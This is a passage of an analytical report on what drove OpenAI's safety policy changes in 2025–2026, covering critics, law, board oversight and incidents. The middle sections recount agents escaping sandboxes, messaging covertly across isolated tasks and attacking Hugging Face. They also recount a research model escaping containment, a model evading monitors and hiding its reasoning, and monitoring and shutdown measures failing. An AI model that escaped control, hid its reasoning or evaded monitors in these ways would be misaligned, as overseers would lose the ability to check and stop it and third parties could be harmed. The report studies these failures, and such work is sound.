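The best public evidence that the committee uses this power is the testimony its chair, Zico Kolter, gave in May 2026 in the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. "There were two times where we sort of formally requested a delay", he said, according to the transcript that Not For Private Gain quotes. The committee's requests for more information had delayed models on many other occasions, and Kolter reported no resistance from the company.

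Kolter testified under oath about the delayed releases, and a delay is a changed decision. But in the quoted testimony, he does not identify the models, the dates or the length of the delays. He had chaired the committee since 2024, so both requests could have come before the attorneys general set their conditions. The lack of resistance is also hard to interpret, because a company would readily accept a delay of a few days.

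Not For Private Gain doubted that the committee had the means to do more. As of September 2026, the committee's members were part-time directors, and there was no public evidence that the nonprofit had staff to help them oversee the company. Kolter was still the only nonprofit director who did not also sit on the company's board, and the deadline for adding another was a month away. The two directors appointed in July serve on both boards and run companies that are notable OpenAI customers.

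OpenAI has also not published the contract that sets out the committee's right of approval, so outsiders can't tell whether "safety and security" covers how the company tests unreleased models or only the decision to release them. The Preparedness Framework does not clarify this, because it was written before the restructuring and does not mention the power the attorneys general secured.

### When critics work through the law

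When the law requires a change, OpenAI would have to make it even if nobody had complained, so the change may be due to the law rather than criticism. Since January 2026, the law has required OpenAI to publish safety summaries with new frontier models.

Criticism and law are parts of the same explanation when critics helped to create the legal duty. Encode AI campaigned for SB 53 as one of its three co-sponsors, and two of its staff later helped to write Not For Private Gain's report on OpenAI. If Encode's work strengthened the law or brought it forward, critics deserve some of the credit for OpenAI's compliance, even if nobody at OpenAI read their work. But Encode described the bill as turning voluntary commitments by OpenAI and other developers into law, so part of what the law requires came from the companies' own policies.

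Each step in such a route adds uncertainty. Suppose, using invented numbers, that there is a 40% chance that SB 53 would have been weaker or later without its sponsors' campaign and, if so, a 70% chance that the difference affected OpenAI's framework. The chance that the campaign influenced the framework by this route is then 28%, although each step looks fairly plausible by itself.

Critics can also make an existing law more effective. California does not carry out routine inspections under SB 53, so someone has to compare OpenAI's model releases with its promises. The Midas Project did this twice in 2026 and complained both times. Neither complaint has led to a known penalty, but the complaints made OpenAI publicly defend how it interprets its own rules, which it had less reason to do when those rules were voluntary.

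### Verdicts on law and criticism

OpenAI says it wrote the Frontier Governance Framework to meet SB 53 and the EU Code, which is **direct** evidence that law produced it. It is **possible** that critics influenced the framework through their work on SB 53. This would become "probable" if drafts of the bill showed that its sponsors had secured a particular duty that OpenAI then adopted.

The evidence that the EU Code led OpenAI to restore manipulation as a category is also **direct**, or nearly so, since OpenAI names the code and SB 53 has no such category. The claim that the April 2025 objections persuaded OpenAI to restore it is **unsupported**. The European legislators who complained about the draft code may have helped keep manipulation in the final version, but they would then have influenced OpenAI only indirectly, through the EU.

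The claim that the Midas Project's complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex caused OpenAI's clarification is **unsupported**, because the clarification was already in the system card when the group objected. It is **possible** that the complaint encouraged OpenAI to put its legal commitments in a separate document. If so, the criticism had an effect, but it left OpenAI's stronger promises with less legal force.

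There is **direct** evidence that the attorneys general influenced the restructuring, because OpenAI credited its talks with them and then agreed to their conditions. It is **possible** that Not For Private Gain also influenced it. The timing and content of the campaign's letter are consistent with that, and OpenAI mentioned civic leaders, but it did not name the campaign, and California had been investigating for about a year. A record of the attorneys general using the letter in their negotiations would make the case much stronger. It is also only **possible** that the attorneys general's conditions led to the delays Kolter described, and the dates of his two requests could show whether this is more or less likely.

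## The 2026 overhaul after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face

OpenAI began its largest safety overhaul in July 2026, before California opened its investigation. OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face's systems during a test of hacking ability. On 7 August, less than three weeks after disclosing the break-in, OpenAI announced that its next model, Astra, might have Critical capability in cybersecurity. The company had expected to update the Preparedness Framework before any model reached that level, but had not done so.

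### Missed warnings from May to July

OpenAI disclosed on 21 July that a combination of its models had escaped from a sandbox, an isolated computing environment, and attacked at least one other company. According to its *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, OpenAI had reduced the models' safeguards to measure their full hacking ability, and nobody had told them to target Hugging Face.

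Not For Private Gain reported in September that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI meant to keep apart, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Around 700 of them joined the weekend-long attack on Hugging Face, and OpenAI had several chances to stop them, according to the report.

- 12 May: The agents start using an improvised message board. A team at OpenAI notices it that month but does not understand its significance.
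- 27 June: Staff link suspicious activity to the test but advise that stopping it "was not required".
- 4 July: The agents crash an internal server. OpenAI rebuilds it, which also erases the message board.
- 7 July: OpenAI resumes the tests. At about this time, the agents find another way to communicate.
- Later in July: The agents attack Hugging Face. OpenAI takes a week to realise that its models are responsible, and does so only after Hugging Face has made the attack public.

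OpenAI already had monitors that read its models' written reasoning, but it acknowledged that they "did not run on the evaluations in this incident". Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist, explained that the company had underestimated what the model could do (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). But OpenAI was running the tests to find out what its models could do, and monitoring only the models it already considered dangerous would miss any that turned out to be more capable than expected.

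### Astra and the first pause

Immediately after the incident, OpenAI stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. It soon restored a more limited way to run code, then checked each project before letting it resume.

On 7 August OpenAI wrote that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra. A model has this capability if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets given only a general goal. OpenAI also said that Astra had played no part in the Hugging Face break-in. It paused any work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements.

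On 18 August OpenAI revealed that it had also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding it for doing tasks well. OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run remained on hold while researchers tested the safeguards on smaller runs.

Fortune reported that OpenAI had never before paused parts of its AI development over safety. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), which OpenAI published the day before it disclosed the break-in, describes a similar step that the company had recently taken. OpenAI suspended staff access to a model trained for long tasks after the model failed in ways that tests before deployment had not caught.

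OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August. In a post on 1 September, it designated Astra its first Critical model, after experts had watched Astra find unknown flaws in a hardened web browser and operating system and turn them into working attacks. In the same post, OpenAI judged Astra's safeguards sufficient for release, and it released the model two days later as GPT-6 Astra.

One of the tests behind that judgement was based on the incident. OpenAI gave models the hardest tasks from the evaluation that had gone wrong, and a tempting opportunity to attack the surrounding systems instead of solving the task. Without its usual safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol, the previous leading model, attempted an attack in 56% of runs, while Astra never did. This is encouraging, but models can behave better when they suspect a test, and OpenAI had chosen a scenario it already knew about.

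### Monitoring, isolation and stopping a run

OpenAI changed how it trains and tests models, as well as how it releases them.

| | Before the incident | August 2026 | By November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | Mainly internal use and frontier training, not every run with tools | All reinforcement learning and tests with tools, for models at least as capable as Sol; all use of Astra with tools | Also stops a job automatically if a model reaches the internet |
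| Isolation | Sandboxes, which the agents escaped | Stronger sandboxes and more barriers between systems | No live internet access for frontier training |
| Stopping a run | No published time limit | Staff pause it within 30 minutes of a top-priority alert unless they can rule out a false alarm | Model output stops within 35 seconds of a decision to halt |
| Evidence before training | Safeguards required during development only for Critical models | Stronger evidence of good behaviour throughout training | Guidelines for written safety documentation before a run continues |

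OpenAI's monitoring starts with simple detectors that inspect a model's internal activity for every piece of text it produces. They pass anything suspicious to automated investigators, which use more computing power to examine the model's actions and any available reasoning. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes, and staff then have another 30 minutes to rule out a false alarm, so a dangerous run could continue for an hour even if everyone followed the rules.

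OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds an average of 20% to the computing a test uses, so a test that runs a model for 1,000 hours of computing would need about 200 more. Monitoring would be a poor use of computing if models learned to hide what they were doing, and there are signs of that. In its September *Safety overview*, OpenAI reported that Astra was better than Sol at controlling its written reasoning and less likely to include incriminating information in it. When researchers told Astra to sabotage certain tasks, it sometimes evaded the company's internal monitors. OpenAI found little sign that Astra would do this unprompted, but concluded that it needed ways to check models without relying on their written reasoning.

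The safety-case guidelines of 28 September address whether to train a model at all. OpenAI wrote that no frontier reinforcement learning run should proceed without structured documentation of its safety, ideally a full safety case of the kind used in aviation and nuclear power. The guidelines cover technical safeguards, working practices and the investigation of misbehaviour by models. OpenAI called safety cases an "aspirational north star", so a run could still go ahead with less rigorous documentation.

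### The escape of 20 September

Twenty-three days after OpenAI restarted its large run, an internal research model escaped a restricted training environment. It found a gap in the network filtering and contacted an outside chatbot while trying to answer a research question. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* reports that a monitor raised an alert within 15 minutes and that a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown then failed, and someone stopped the run by hand about two and a half hours later.

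The new monitoring worked, but stopping the run took far longer than OpenAI's rules allowed. In August, the company had expected staff to pause a run within 30 minutes if they could not dismiss a top-priority alert. Someone acknowledged this alert almost immediately, yet the run continued for more than two hours past that limit. The harm seems to have been small, but the same delay would matter much more if the model were attacking another company.

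In late September OpenAI announced that it had stopped training its most capable models, evaluating them, and running them with tools until it could validate its fixes and test them against further attacks. This pause was broader than the one in August, which had mainly covered reinforcement learning on models intended for release. OpenAI also abandoned further training of the model that escaped and planned a new training run with better alignment.

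OpenAI announced on 23 October that it had resumed training its models and using them internally after tightening security and blocking internet access, according to KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*. *Securing our frontier model training environment*, which OpenAI published the same day, describes how the company used its strongest models to attack the new barriers. The models found new routes to the internet and ways to communicate across tasks that OpenAI had meant to isolate. OpenAI was now deliberately looking for both kinds of weakness that agents had exploited in the Hugging Face incident.

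OpenAI then built a central system for stopping research jobs. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a system that halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene, even if the system itself fails. This addresses the failed shutdown in September. It does not help if people hesitate, because the 35 seconds start only after someone decides to act. In June, staff had seen the warning signs and decided to let the test continue. To address hesitation, OpenAI now stops a job automatically when monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet, according to the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026).

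The rule comes from OpenAI's account of 18 November, which describes safeguards at three stages: research, use by staff and release to the public. A model must pass a review before it moves to the next stage.

### What version 2 had promised

In version 2, OpenAI expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical capability, and promised to halt development of such a model until it had specified suitable safeguards.

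OpenAI did not make the expected update in time. It had released its first model with a High cyber rating in February 2026, so it had about six months' notice that the next threshold might be close. On 18 August, after the Astra finding, it promised a rewrite, but it released Astra 16 days later under the old text. OpenAI had only said it expected to make the update, not committed to it, but it had also used the expected update to justify leaving the Critical safeguards blank.

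It is harder to judge whether OpenAI obeyed the halting rule. On 7 August, the company listed new controls for Astra, including isolated test environments and stronger protection of the model's weights, and paused Astra work that fell short of them. It could argue that it had now specified the safeguards, so work that met them could continue. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) also reported that the framework required the slowdown.

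But the list named types of control without saying how well they had to work, so nobody outside OpenAI could tell what a Critical standard was or when the halt should end. OpenAI did not designate Astra as Critical until 1 September, and it declared the safeguards sufficient that same day. By these dates, the mandatory halt lasted no time. OpenAI had paused earlier in response to a possible Critical capability, and it deserves some credit for that caution.

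Not For Private Gain objected that OpenAI was improvising its Astra safeguards "at the moment of need" instead of drawing on existing standards. The group's evidence supports this objection. The group also noted that OpenAI had promised to review the framework at least once a year, though a review doesn't have to produce a new version.

OpenAI does not appear to have published a revised framework by the start of December 2026. On 28 September it was still "working on a framework to codify these practices", and in early November the newest entries on its Safety page did not include one. The 18 November account describes current practice but does not replace version 2, so the new rules are spread over at least seven posts. The revision does not seem to have a legal deadline, because OpenAI designated a different document, its Frontier Governance Framework, as its policy under SB 53.

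This leaves a gap outside cybersecurity. If a model reached Critical capability in biology or AI self-improvement, OpenAI would again be working from a document that requires it to stop until it decides what to do.

### The break-in and the Astra finding

On 18 August, OpenAI gave slightly different reasons in its post and in its briefing to reporters. In the post, it said that the Hugging Face incident, the Astra finding and fast progress in its research had "added urgency" to existing work. Fortune reported that at the briefing OpenAI described the measures as "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". Axios paraphrased the company more mildly, as saying that the measures were not simply a reaction but part of a broader tightening of standards.

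The milder version is believable. However, OpenAI described a direct reaction when it wrote that it had stopped certain research runs "immediately following" the incident. It also had reasons to play down the connection. Calling the overhaul a reaction would suggest that its earlier controls had been inadequate, and California opened an investigation that same month.

The details of the new rules help to separate the two causes. OpenAI extended monitoring to training and tests of every model at least as capable as Sol, which it had rated High. The incident explains this change, because the agents had escaped during unmonitored tests. A Critical finding about Astra does not explain why OpenAI would start monitoring tests of a weaker model. But OpenAI explicitly linked its monitoring of all Astra's tool use to its conclusion of 7 August.

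OpenAI had also acted on capability findings before, without an incident to prompt it. In June 2025, it announced stronger safeguards and more testing because its models were approaching the High threshold in biology. It would probably have restricted Astra even without the attack on Hugging Face. But OpenAI interpreted Astra's test results weeks after a serious security failure, which may have made it more willing to admit that it could not rule out the worst case.

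Not every lab paused after such incidents. According to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), Anthropic found that its own models had breached real systems during tests, but argued that its safeguards prevented the kind of behaviour that might require a pause like OpenAI's. This suggests that a breach alone need not lead a company to stop training, although the comparison is imperfect because Not For Private Gain considered OpenAI's incident arguably the most serious of its kind. Sam Altman also said at the time that OpenAI's unreleased models showed "various degrees of misalignment", which would have been a reason for caution even without the breach.

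### Warnings that came before the incident

In January 2025, eighteen months before the break-in, METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* described the general danger. METR argued that a model used inside a company, or even one still in training, could sabotage research or copy itself out of the company's control. It wrote that testing a model shortly before release "does nothing" to catch such behaviour. METR wanted developers of the most dangerous systems to adopt strong security long before release, as laboratories do with dangerous pathogens.

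OpenAI gave a very similar explanation in August 2026, writing that the risks of developing and testing models internally grow as the models become more capable. The company had already accepted much of this argument on paper in April 2025, since version 2 covered powerful internal agents and the development of Critical models. But version 2's table of required safeguards did not mention capability tests.

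METR's warning therefore did not determine when OpenAI closed the gap. The similarity between the warning and the overhaul is also weaker evidence of influence than it looks, because anyone investigating the break-in would have concluded, even without reading METR, that OpenAI should monitor its tests.

On 20 July, OpenAI reported that while developing better monitoring for the long-running model, its staff had replayed situations in which the model had previously misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions, and staff judged the missed ones to be of low severity. The post appeared only a day before the disclosure, but the suspension, the new tests and the replays must have taken longer than that, so OpenAI was already improving its monitoring before the public knew about the Hugging Face break-in. This supports its claim that the August measures were part of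 broader work, but it also makes the missing monitors harder to excuse. According to Not For Private Gain, one employee admitted that "related incidents have been happening for a while".

Safety cases are the better evidence that outside ideas shaped the response, because requiring a structured written argument before each training run is a less obvious reaction to a sandbox escape than building a stronger sandbox. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) had urged governments to encourage companies to produce and share such arguments almost two years before OpenAI issued its guidelines. Google DeepMind had proposed them too. OpenAI applied the idea to training as well as release, and cited other safety-critical industries as its model. By 2026 the idea was common enough that OpenAI could have taken it from researchers, a rival, or engineers in another field.

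Former employees and other public critics became louder in September. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) linked OpenAI's more cautious tone to viral warnings from former researchers, resignations and reports of agents escaping their sandboxes. By then, Altman was discussing a voluntary pause with rival labs. Public pressure might have influenced how openly OpenAI discussed its second pause, but the company stopped because the model escaped. There was also political pressure at the time. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) noted that the announcement about GPT-6.1 Astra, the model OpenAI held back that month, came the day before AI executives were due to meet President Trump.

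The critics' strongest point is that OpenAI promised a new framework only after a serious incident. Not For Private Gain gave OpenAI credit for the promise, but argued that updating the framework after such an incident "suggests it is not serving its intended purpose". OpenAI wrote the framework to prepare for dangerous abilities before they caused harm. A close reading of version 2 had pointed out in April 2025 that the space for Critical safeguards was blank, and OpenAI left it blank for sixteen months.

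### Verdict on the 2026 overhaul

There is direct evidence that the Hugging Face incident and the Astra finding caused the August changes, because OpenAI named both as reasons. The incident best explains the first stop on research runs and the wider monitoring of tests, while the finding best explains the special restrictions on Astra. There is also direct evidence that the escape of 20 September caused the second pause.

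No evidence supports the claim that earlier criticism determined when OpenAI acted. OpenAI had known about the missing Critical safeguards and the risks of internal use for more than a year, but it acted within weeks after its own models caused harm. Not For Private Gain's September report came too late to have prompted the August measures, and OpenAI has not yet replaced the framework that the report criticized as outdated.

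It is **possible** that earlier warnings shaped the overhaul's content. This is more likely for safety cases than for monitoring, since the incident alone would have led OpenAI to monitor its tests. METR's review of the company's internal monitoring, published in October, may have affected later details. The verdict would rise to "probable" if the revised framework or its drafts showed that OpenAI had adopted particular requirements from outside proposals.

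## Criticism OpenAI did not act on, and the company's own priorities

OpenAI has so many critics that almost anything it does will match an earlier demand. Most of its well-known safety changes came after complaints, but this alone does not show that critics have much influence. Judging their influence requires comparing the demands OpenAI met with those it ignored.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that OpenAI could make 40 safety changes and critics have asked for 30 of them. If OpenAI ignores the critics and makes ten changes for its own reasons, it will on average make a quarter of the changes critics asked for and a quarter of those nobody mentioned, so the criticism has no effect. But on average seven or eight of the ten will be changes critics wanted, and anyone who studied only those ten would wrongly conclude that criticism usually works.

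### Ten demands and their outcomes

Critics made the ten demands below in public from 2023 to 2026. Some are complaints that only imply a demand, but each is specific enough to check against OpenAI's documents or launches. The Future of Life Institute's *The most urgent warning shot yet* reports that more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies appealed in July 2026 for "tools" to slow down. The list omits this appeal because many different steps could count as meeting it.

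Three of the demands come from the *AI Safety Index*, the Future of Life Institute's report card on AI companies. The institute published the first edition in 2024 and others in July 2025, December 2025 and July 2026.

| Demand | Who and when | OpenAI's practice by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Lower the thresholds for Critical capability | *On OpenAI’s Preparedness Framework*, December 2023 | Mixed: lower in cybersecurity, higher in biology |
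| Let outsiders validate risk assessments and compliance | Future of Life Institute, December 2024 | Mixed: away in April 2025, partly towards in November 2026 |
| Control the dangers of models before their public release | METR, January 2025 | Towards, mainly after the Hugging Face break-in |
| Allow more time for safety tests | Testers quoted by the Financial Times, April 2025 | Stayed |
| Test versions fine-tuned for dangerous skills | Steven Adler, April 2025 | Away, except for models with released weights |
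| Keep persuasion in the framework | Miranda Bogen and others, April 2025 | Stayed outside it |
| Publish system cards for models such as GPT-4.1 | Critics of its launch, April 2025 | Towards, except for Pro models |
| Specify safeguards for Critical models | Zach Stein-Perlman, April 2025 | Towards, but only for Astra |
| Make thresholds measurable and enforceable | Future of Life Institute, December 2025 | Stayed |
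| End the leadership's power to overrule the Safety Advisory Group | Future of Life Institute, July 2026 | Stayed |

OpenAI moved towards three of the ten demands, did not move on four, moved away from one and had mixed results on the other two. For two of the three it moved towards, the Hugging Face break-in or the arrival of Astra explains the timing better than the demand does. Critics may have influenced the third, which concerned system cards.

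The count is only a rough guide. If it included the release from the exit contracts and METR's request for background information, OpenAI would have moved towards meeting five of twelve demands. Critics also had much less time to get results from a demand made in July 2026 than from one made in 2023. The ten demands are not a random sample, and even if they were, three successes would be consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%. The table is better evidence that OpenAI often leaves specific public demands unmet than of the rate at which it does so.

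The oldest demand had a mixed result because OpenAI rewrote each threshold separately. Under the beta, a model could reach Critical in cybersecurity by finding and exploiting unknown flaws "across all software projects". In version 2, OpenAI changed this to "many hardened real-world critical systems", which is easier to reach, and Astra reached the Critical threshold in 2026. In biology, OpenAI made Critical harder to reach. The beta also rated a model Critical if it let anyone, even someone without training, make a known threat. OpenAI dropped that criterion, so it could now rate such a model High and keep developing it.

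### Final authority, outside checks, drills and reviews

The chief executive had the final say under the beta and still has it under version 2. Version 2 also gave the leadership more freedom in choosing its advisers. Under the beta, OpenAI planned to consult the board when appointing the Safety Advisory Group's members, but version 2 doesn't mention consultation. The leadership decides on changes to the framework, so any proposal to limit the chief executive's power would go to the chief executive, although the board could reverse the decision.

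In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute recommended that OpenAI remove its leadership's ability to override the group. That change alone might achieve little, because the leadership could replace any member who blocked too many launches. The attorneys general of California and Delaware placed a stronger limit on the chief executive by securing the Safety and Security Committee's power to halt a release.

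They also required a second director who serves only on the nonprofit's board. OpenAI filled that seat on 9 September 2026 with Paul Christiano, a researcher with a background in AI safety. *OpenAI Report Card*, a campaign website, called this the bare minimum, since the nonprofit's other nine directors also sit on the company's board.

Version 2 is weaker than the beta on outside checks. The beta said independent third parties "will" audit OpenAI's test results by reproducing them or reviewing the methods. In version 2, OpenAI promises outside testing only if it decides a launch warrants it, and then only "when available and feasible". The Safety Advisory Group "may" also ask for an independent opinion. OpenAI kept a firm commitment to outside audits only for its security controls, such as those that protect a model's weights from theft.

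An audit also serves a different purpose from an outside test, because a tester examines the model and adds new evidence, while an auditor checks whether OpenAI's own evidence is sound. The beta's promise of audits was less strict than it looked, since its worked examples assumed that OpenAI could find "qualified and effective auditors". But OpenAI could have retained the promise with that exception.

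OpenAI used outside testers more than version 2 requires. The Future of Life Institute ranked it first for risk assessment in July 2026, partly because of the range of its outside testing. But the institute's reviewers found that almost no company had a truly independent review of its evaluations.

In November OpenAI moved closer to an audit. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced that METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire would assess the alignment of OpenAI's models and the company's safeguards and monitoring. The rules cover a secure workspace on site, discussions with employees, disputes, conflicts of interest and publication. It is **possible** that the demand for independent validation influenced this pilot, but the Hugging Face break-in and METR's review of OpenAI's monitoring are at least equally plausible causes.

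In version 2, OpenAI gave safety drills lower priority, which none of its main critics had asked for. In the beta, it had called preparation for fast-moving emergencies "a critical part of this process" and wanted staff to build "muscle memory" and test their response against the pressures of the company's business and culture. In version 2, it said that continuous attempts to break its safeguards were "more durable". Such attempts are a good way to find a weak safeguard, but they don't test what people do when one fails.

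OpenAI kept the framework's fast-track procedure for urgent risks but gave less priority to practising for them. The incidents of 2026 exposed this difference. In June, staff let a suspicious test continue, and in September an automatic shutdown failed. A realistic drill might have revealed both problems.

OpenAI promised yearly reviews in version 2 of the framework, and the first was due by April 2026. Not For Private Gain found in September that the framework was 17 months old and still did not mention that OpenAI now consisted of a nonprofit and a public benefit corporation. By December the text was almost 20 months old. OpenAI may have done the review and decided that no change was needed, but it does not appear to have announced a result.

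### Four editions of the AI Safety Index

The AI Safety Index partly corrects for studying only the changes OpenAI made, because its reviewers make recommendations before anyone knows which ones OpenAI will follow. They grade each company on public evidence and its answers to a survey. The first edition's advice on independent validation applied to every company, and later editions address OpenAI by name.

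| Recommendation | Editions | Outcome by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Independent validation or audit | December 2024, December 2025 | Pilot from November 2026 |
| Rebuild lost safety teams | July 2025 | No public sign of it, and more departures |
| Show renewed commitment to the mission | July 2025 | Unclear |
| Keep the nonprofit's powers strong | July 2025 | Partly met, through the attorneys general |
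| Measurable and enforceable thresholds | December 2025, July 2026 | Unmet |
| Bring public policy positions into line with safety commitments | December 2025, July 2026 | Partly met by OpenAI's call for a stricter California law |
| Do more to prevent AI psychosis and suicide | December 2025 | Partly met by new tests |
| Remove the leadership's power to override advice | July 2026 | Unmet |
| Assess internal risks before broad internal use | July 2026 | Largely met from September 2026 |

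A recommendation can disappear from the list even if OpenAI has not acted on it. The advice to rebuild safety teams, for example, appeared only in the July 2025 edition, and OpenAI lost more of its safety leaders afterward. The institute prints only a few recommendations per company, and the panel and indicators change between editions.

OpenAI's clearest repeated failure concerns measurable thresholds, since it still gives no figure for how much remaining risk it would accept. Reviewers made similar complaints about the other leading companies, so the problem is probably not unique to OpenAI. Without an agreed method for estimating that risk, a number would also be hard to justify. The July 2026 recommendation also called for a promise to notify the authorities when a model crosses a threshold, which OpenAI could have made more easily.

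One of the reviewers' recommendations concerned internal use. OpenAI had disclosed that outside testing of its models finished only after "some period of broad internal use", and the reviewers concluded that this earlier period was largely unassessed. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) covered the index on 7 July. That same day, OpenAI resumed the tests from which its agents later attacked Hugging Face. By September, OpenAI required a model to pass an alignment test before staff could use it. The reviewers had identified the right weakness, but the break-in is a much better explanation for the change than their recommendation.

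Evidence on whether OpenAI's mission has changed is ambiguous. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had removed the word "safely" from the mission statement in its tax filing. The new wording says that artificial general intelligence should benefit all of humanity, but version 2 of the framework already opened with essentially the same sentence. Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* reports a more concrete loss. OpenAI created the team in 2024 to promote the mission, then later disbanded it and moved its seven employees elsewhere.

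OpenAI's overall score changed little, from 2.10 in July 2025 to 2.31 that December and 2.28 in July 2026, on a scale where a C is 2.0 and a B is 3.0. The scores are partly subjective, because each reviewer decides how to weight the indicators. The institute also campaigns on AI risk, and one reviewer founded Encode, which co-sponsored SB 53.

The July 2026 edition used evidence only up to 3 June. It criticised OpenAI and three rivals for weakening or abandoning promises to pause even if competitors did not. A reviewer cited the clause on rivals' conduct in OpenAI's framework. Within two months OpenAI had paused some of its training without waiting for its competitors. The framework was as weak as the reviewers had found, but OpenAI did more than it required.

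### Frequent releases and stronger models

OpenAI's own plans explain much of version 2. OpenAI said it made the update partly because releases were coming "more often than ever", which called for automated tests, and because stronger models would need reliable protections.

If OpenAI wanted to release models more often, we would expect it to reduce the work needed for each launch, and version 2 does this in several places. Under the beta, staff were to repeat their tests whenever a model's "effective compute", which combines the computing power used in training with gains from better algorithms, more than doubled. A model with 100 times its predecessor's effective compute would therefore have needed about six rounds of tests. Under version 2, OpenAI instead tests at a point it considers suitable during development, and only if its forecasts suggest that the model might pose a severe risk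 before release.

The automated tests and the reuse of old safeguards save time too. OpenAI also exempts most models it derives from one already found to be below the High threshold, unless it has reason to expect a large jump in ability. Critics mostly wanted more testing, so if OpenAI had been following their demands, we would expect changes in the opposite direction.

OpenAI expected its models to reach High capability soon, which would explain a different set of changes, including Safeguards Reports, stricter security and the end of the beta's second round of capability tests. Critics had asked for some of these too. But OpenAI's expectation also explains the timing, because three months later it released ChatGPT agent, the first model it treated as High in biology.

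OpenAI's own account is **direct** evidence that these priorities produced the automated tests and the new safeguards process. The faster release schedule is also a **probable** cause of the conditional wording on outside testing. An outside evaluation can take weeks, and OpenAI lists outside assessments among the "deep dives" that supplement its automated tests. The release schedule is only a **possible** cause of the lower priority for drills, because OpenAI gave a separate reason for that change.

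These priorities do not explain why OpenAI released former employees from their exit contracts or let METR read its models' reasoning. They also do not easily explain the pause after a model escaped in September 2026. In August, though, OpenAI had stressed that holding back its largest run was "not a pause on all research, training, or customer-facing products". An accident forced the company to slow down, and it tried to limit the effect on the rest of its business.

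Commercial interest can explain almost any decision, since even an expensive safety measure might protect a company's reputation, so the explanation is useful only if it rules something out. One testable version is that OpenAI accepts demands that cost little and refuses those that would slow its launches or limit its leaders. Most of the ten demands fit this pattern. OpenAI published more system cards but did not lengthen its tests, fine-tune every major model or give up its leaders' final say. The main exception is controls on unreleased models, because they were expensive, and OpenAI adopted most of them only after the break-in.

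### Did OpenAI disband its preparedness team?

In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team at the end of July. The team had assessed whether models posed catastrophic risks and designed ways to contain them. According to TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026), the newspaper said senior staff in existing teams had taken over the work, with separate people responsible for biology and cybersecurity. Nobody appeared to have lost their job.

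OpenAI denied the report on 18 August. "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team", a spokesperson told TNW, adding that the research leaders for all three tracked areas reported to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. Engadget's *OpenAI denies disbanding its preparedness team* reported that the company said it had made only one change of leadership. Dylan Scandinaro, who had run the team for about five months, had moved to work on AI systems that improve themselves.

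The headlines overstate the disagreement between the two accounts. TNW noted that OpenAI did not dispute that responsibility was divided among senior staff. The accounts differ on whether people who work in separate teams under one head of safety still make up a preparedness team. OpenAI has not published whether those people still meet, share a budget and produce a joint assessment, which outsiders would need to know to settle the question.

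The framework doesn't settle the question either. The beta required a dedicated Preparedness team to run the tests, forecast new risks and send a monthly report to the leadership and the board. Version 2, which replaced the beta more than a year before the dispute, gives no task to a team of that name. OpenAI could therefore have disbanded the team without breaking its current policy.

A link between the reorganisation and OpenAI's planned stock-market listing is plausible but unproven. Engadget reported that OpenAI described the reorganisation as part of a "streamlining process" before the listing, after Altman had told staff to cut back on "side quests". CTech's *OpenAI disbands team tasked with preparing for catastrophic AI risks* put the company's potential value at $1 trillion. A listing gives a company a reason to simplify its structure, but safety failures could also frighten investors,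 so the plan to list isn't enough to infer that OpenAI would weaken its preparation for catastrophic risks in particular.

Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) reported that Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, and Chloé Bakalar, the head of ethics, had both left. OpenAI had also dissolved two earlier safety groups, the superalignment and AGI readiness teams. It may have hired other safety staff without announcing it, but there is little public evidence that it followed the July 2025 advice to rebuild.

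A company can also have good reasons to reject its critics' advice, and splitting up a safety team is one example. Colleagues may send warnings to a central team and then forget them, while specialists who work beside the engineers can spot a problem earlier and fix it. TNW pointed out that many security organisations have spread out their staff for this reason. But with the staff spread out, no single group may notice when several moderate risks add up to a serious one.

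OpenAI's decisions since then give the new arrangement some support. A week after the reported break-up, the company said it could not rule out Critical capability in Astra. In September it cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, and Jain publicly explained why. In both cases, though, the warning signs came from tests of a single model. No harder case has yet come up in public, such as a model that falls just short of the threshold in both biology and cybersecurity but could combine the two.
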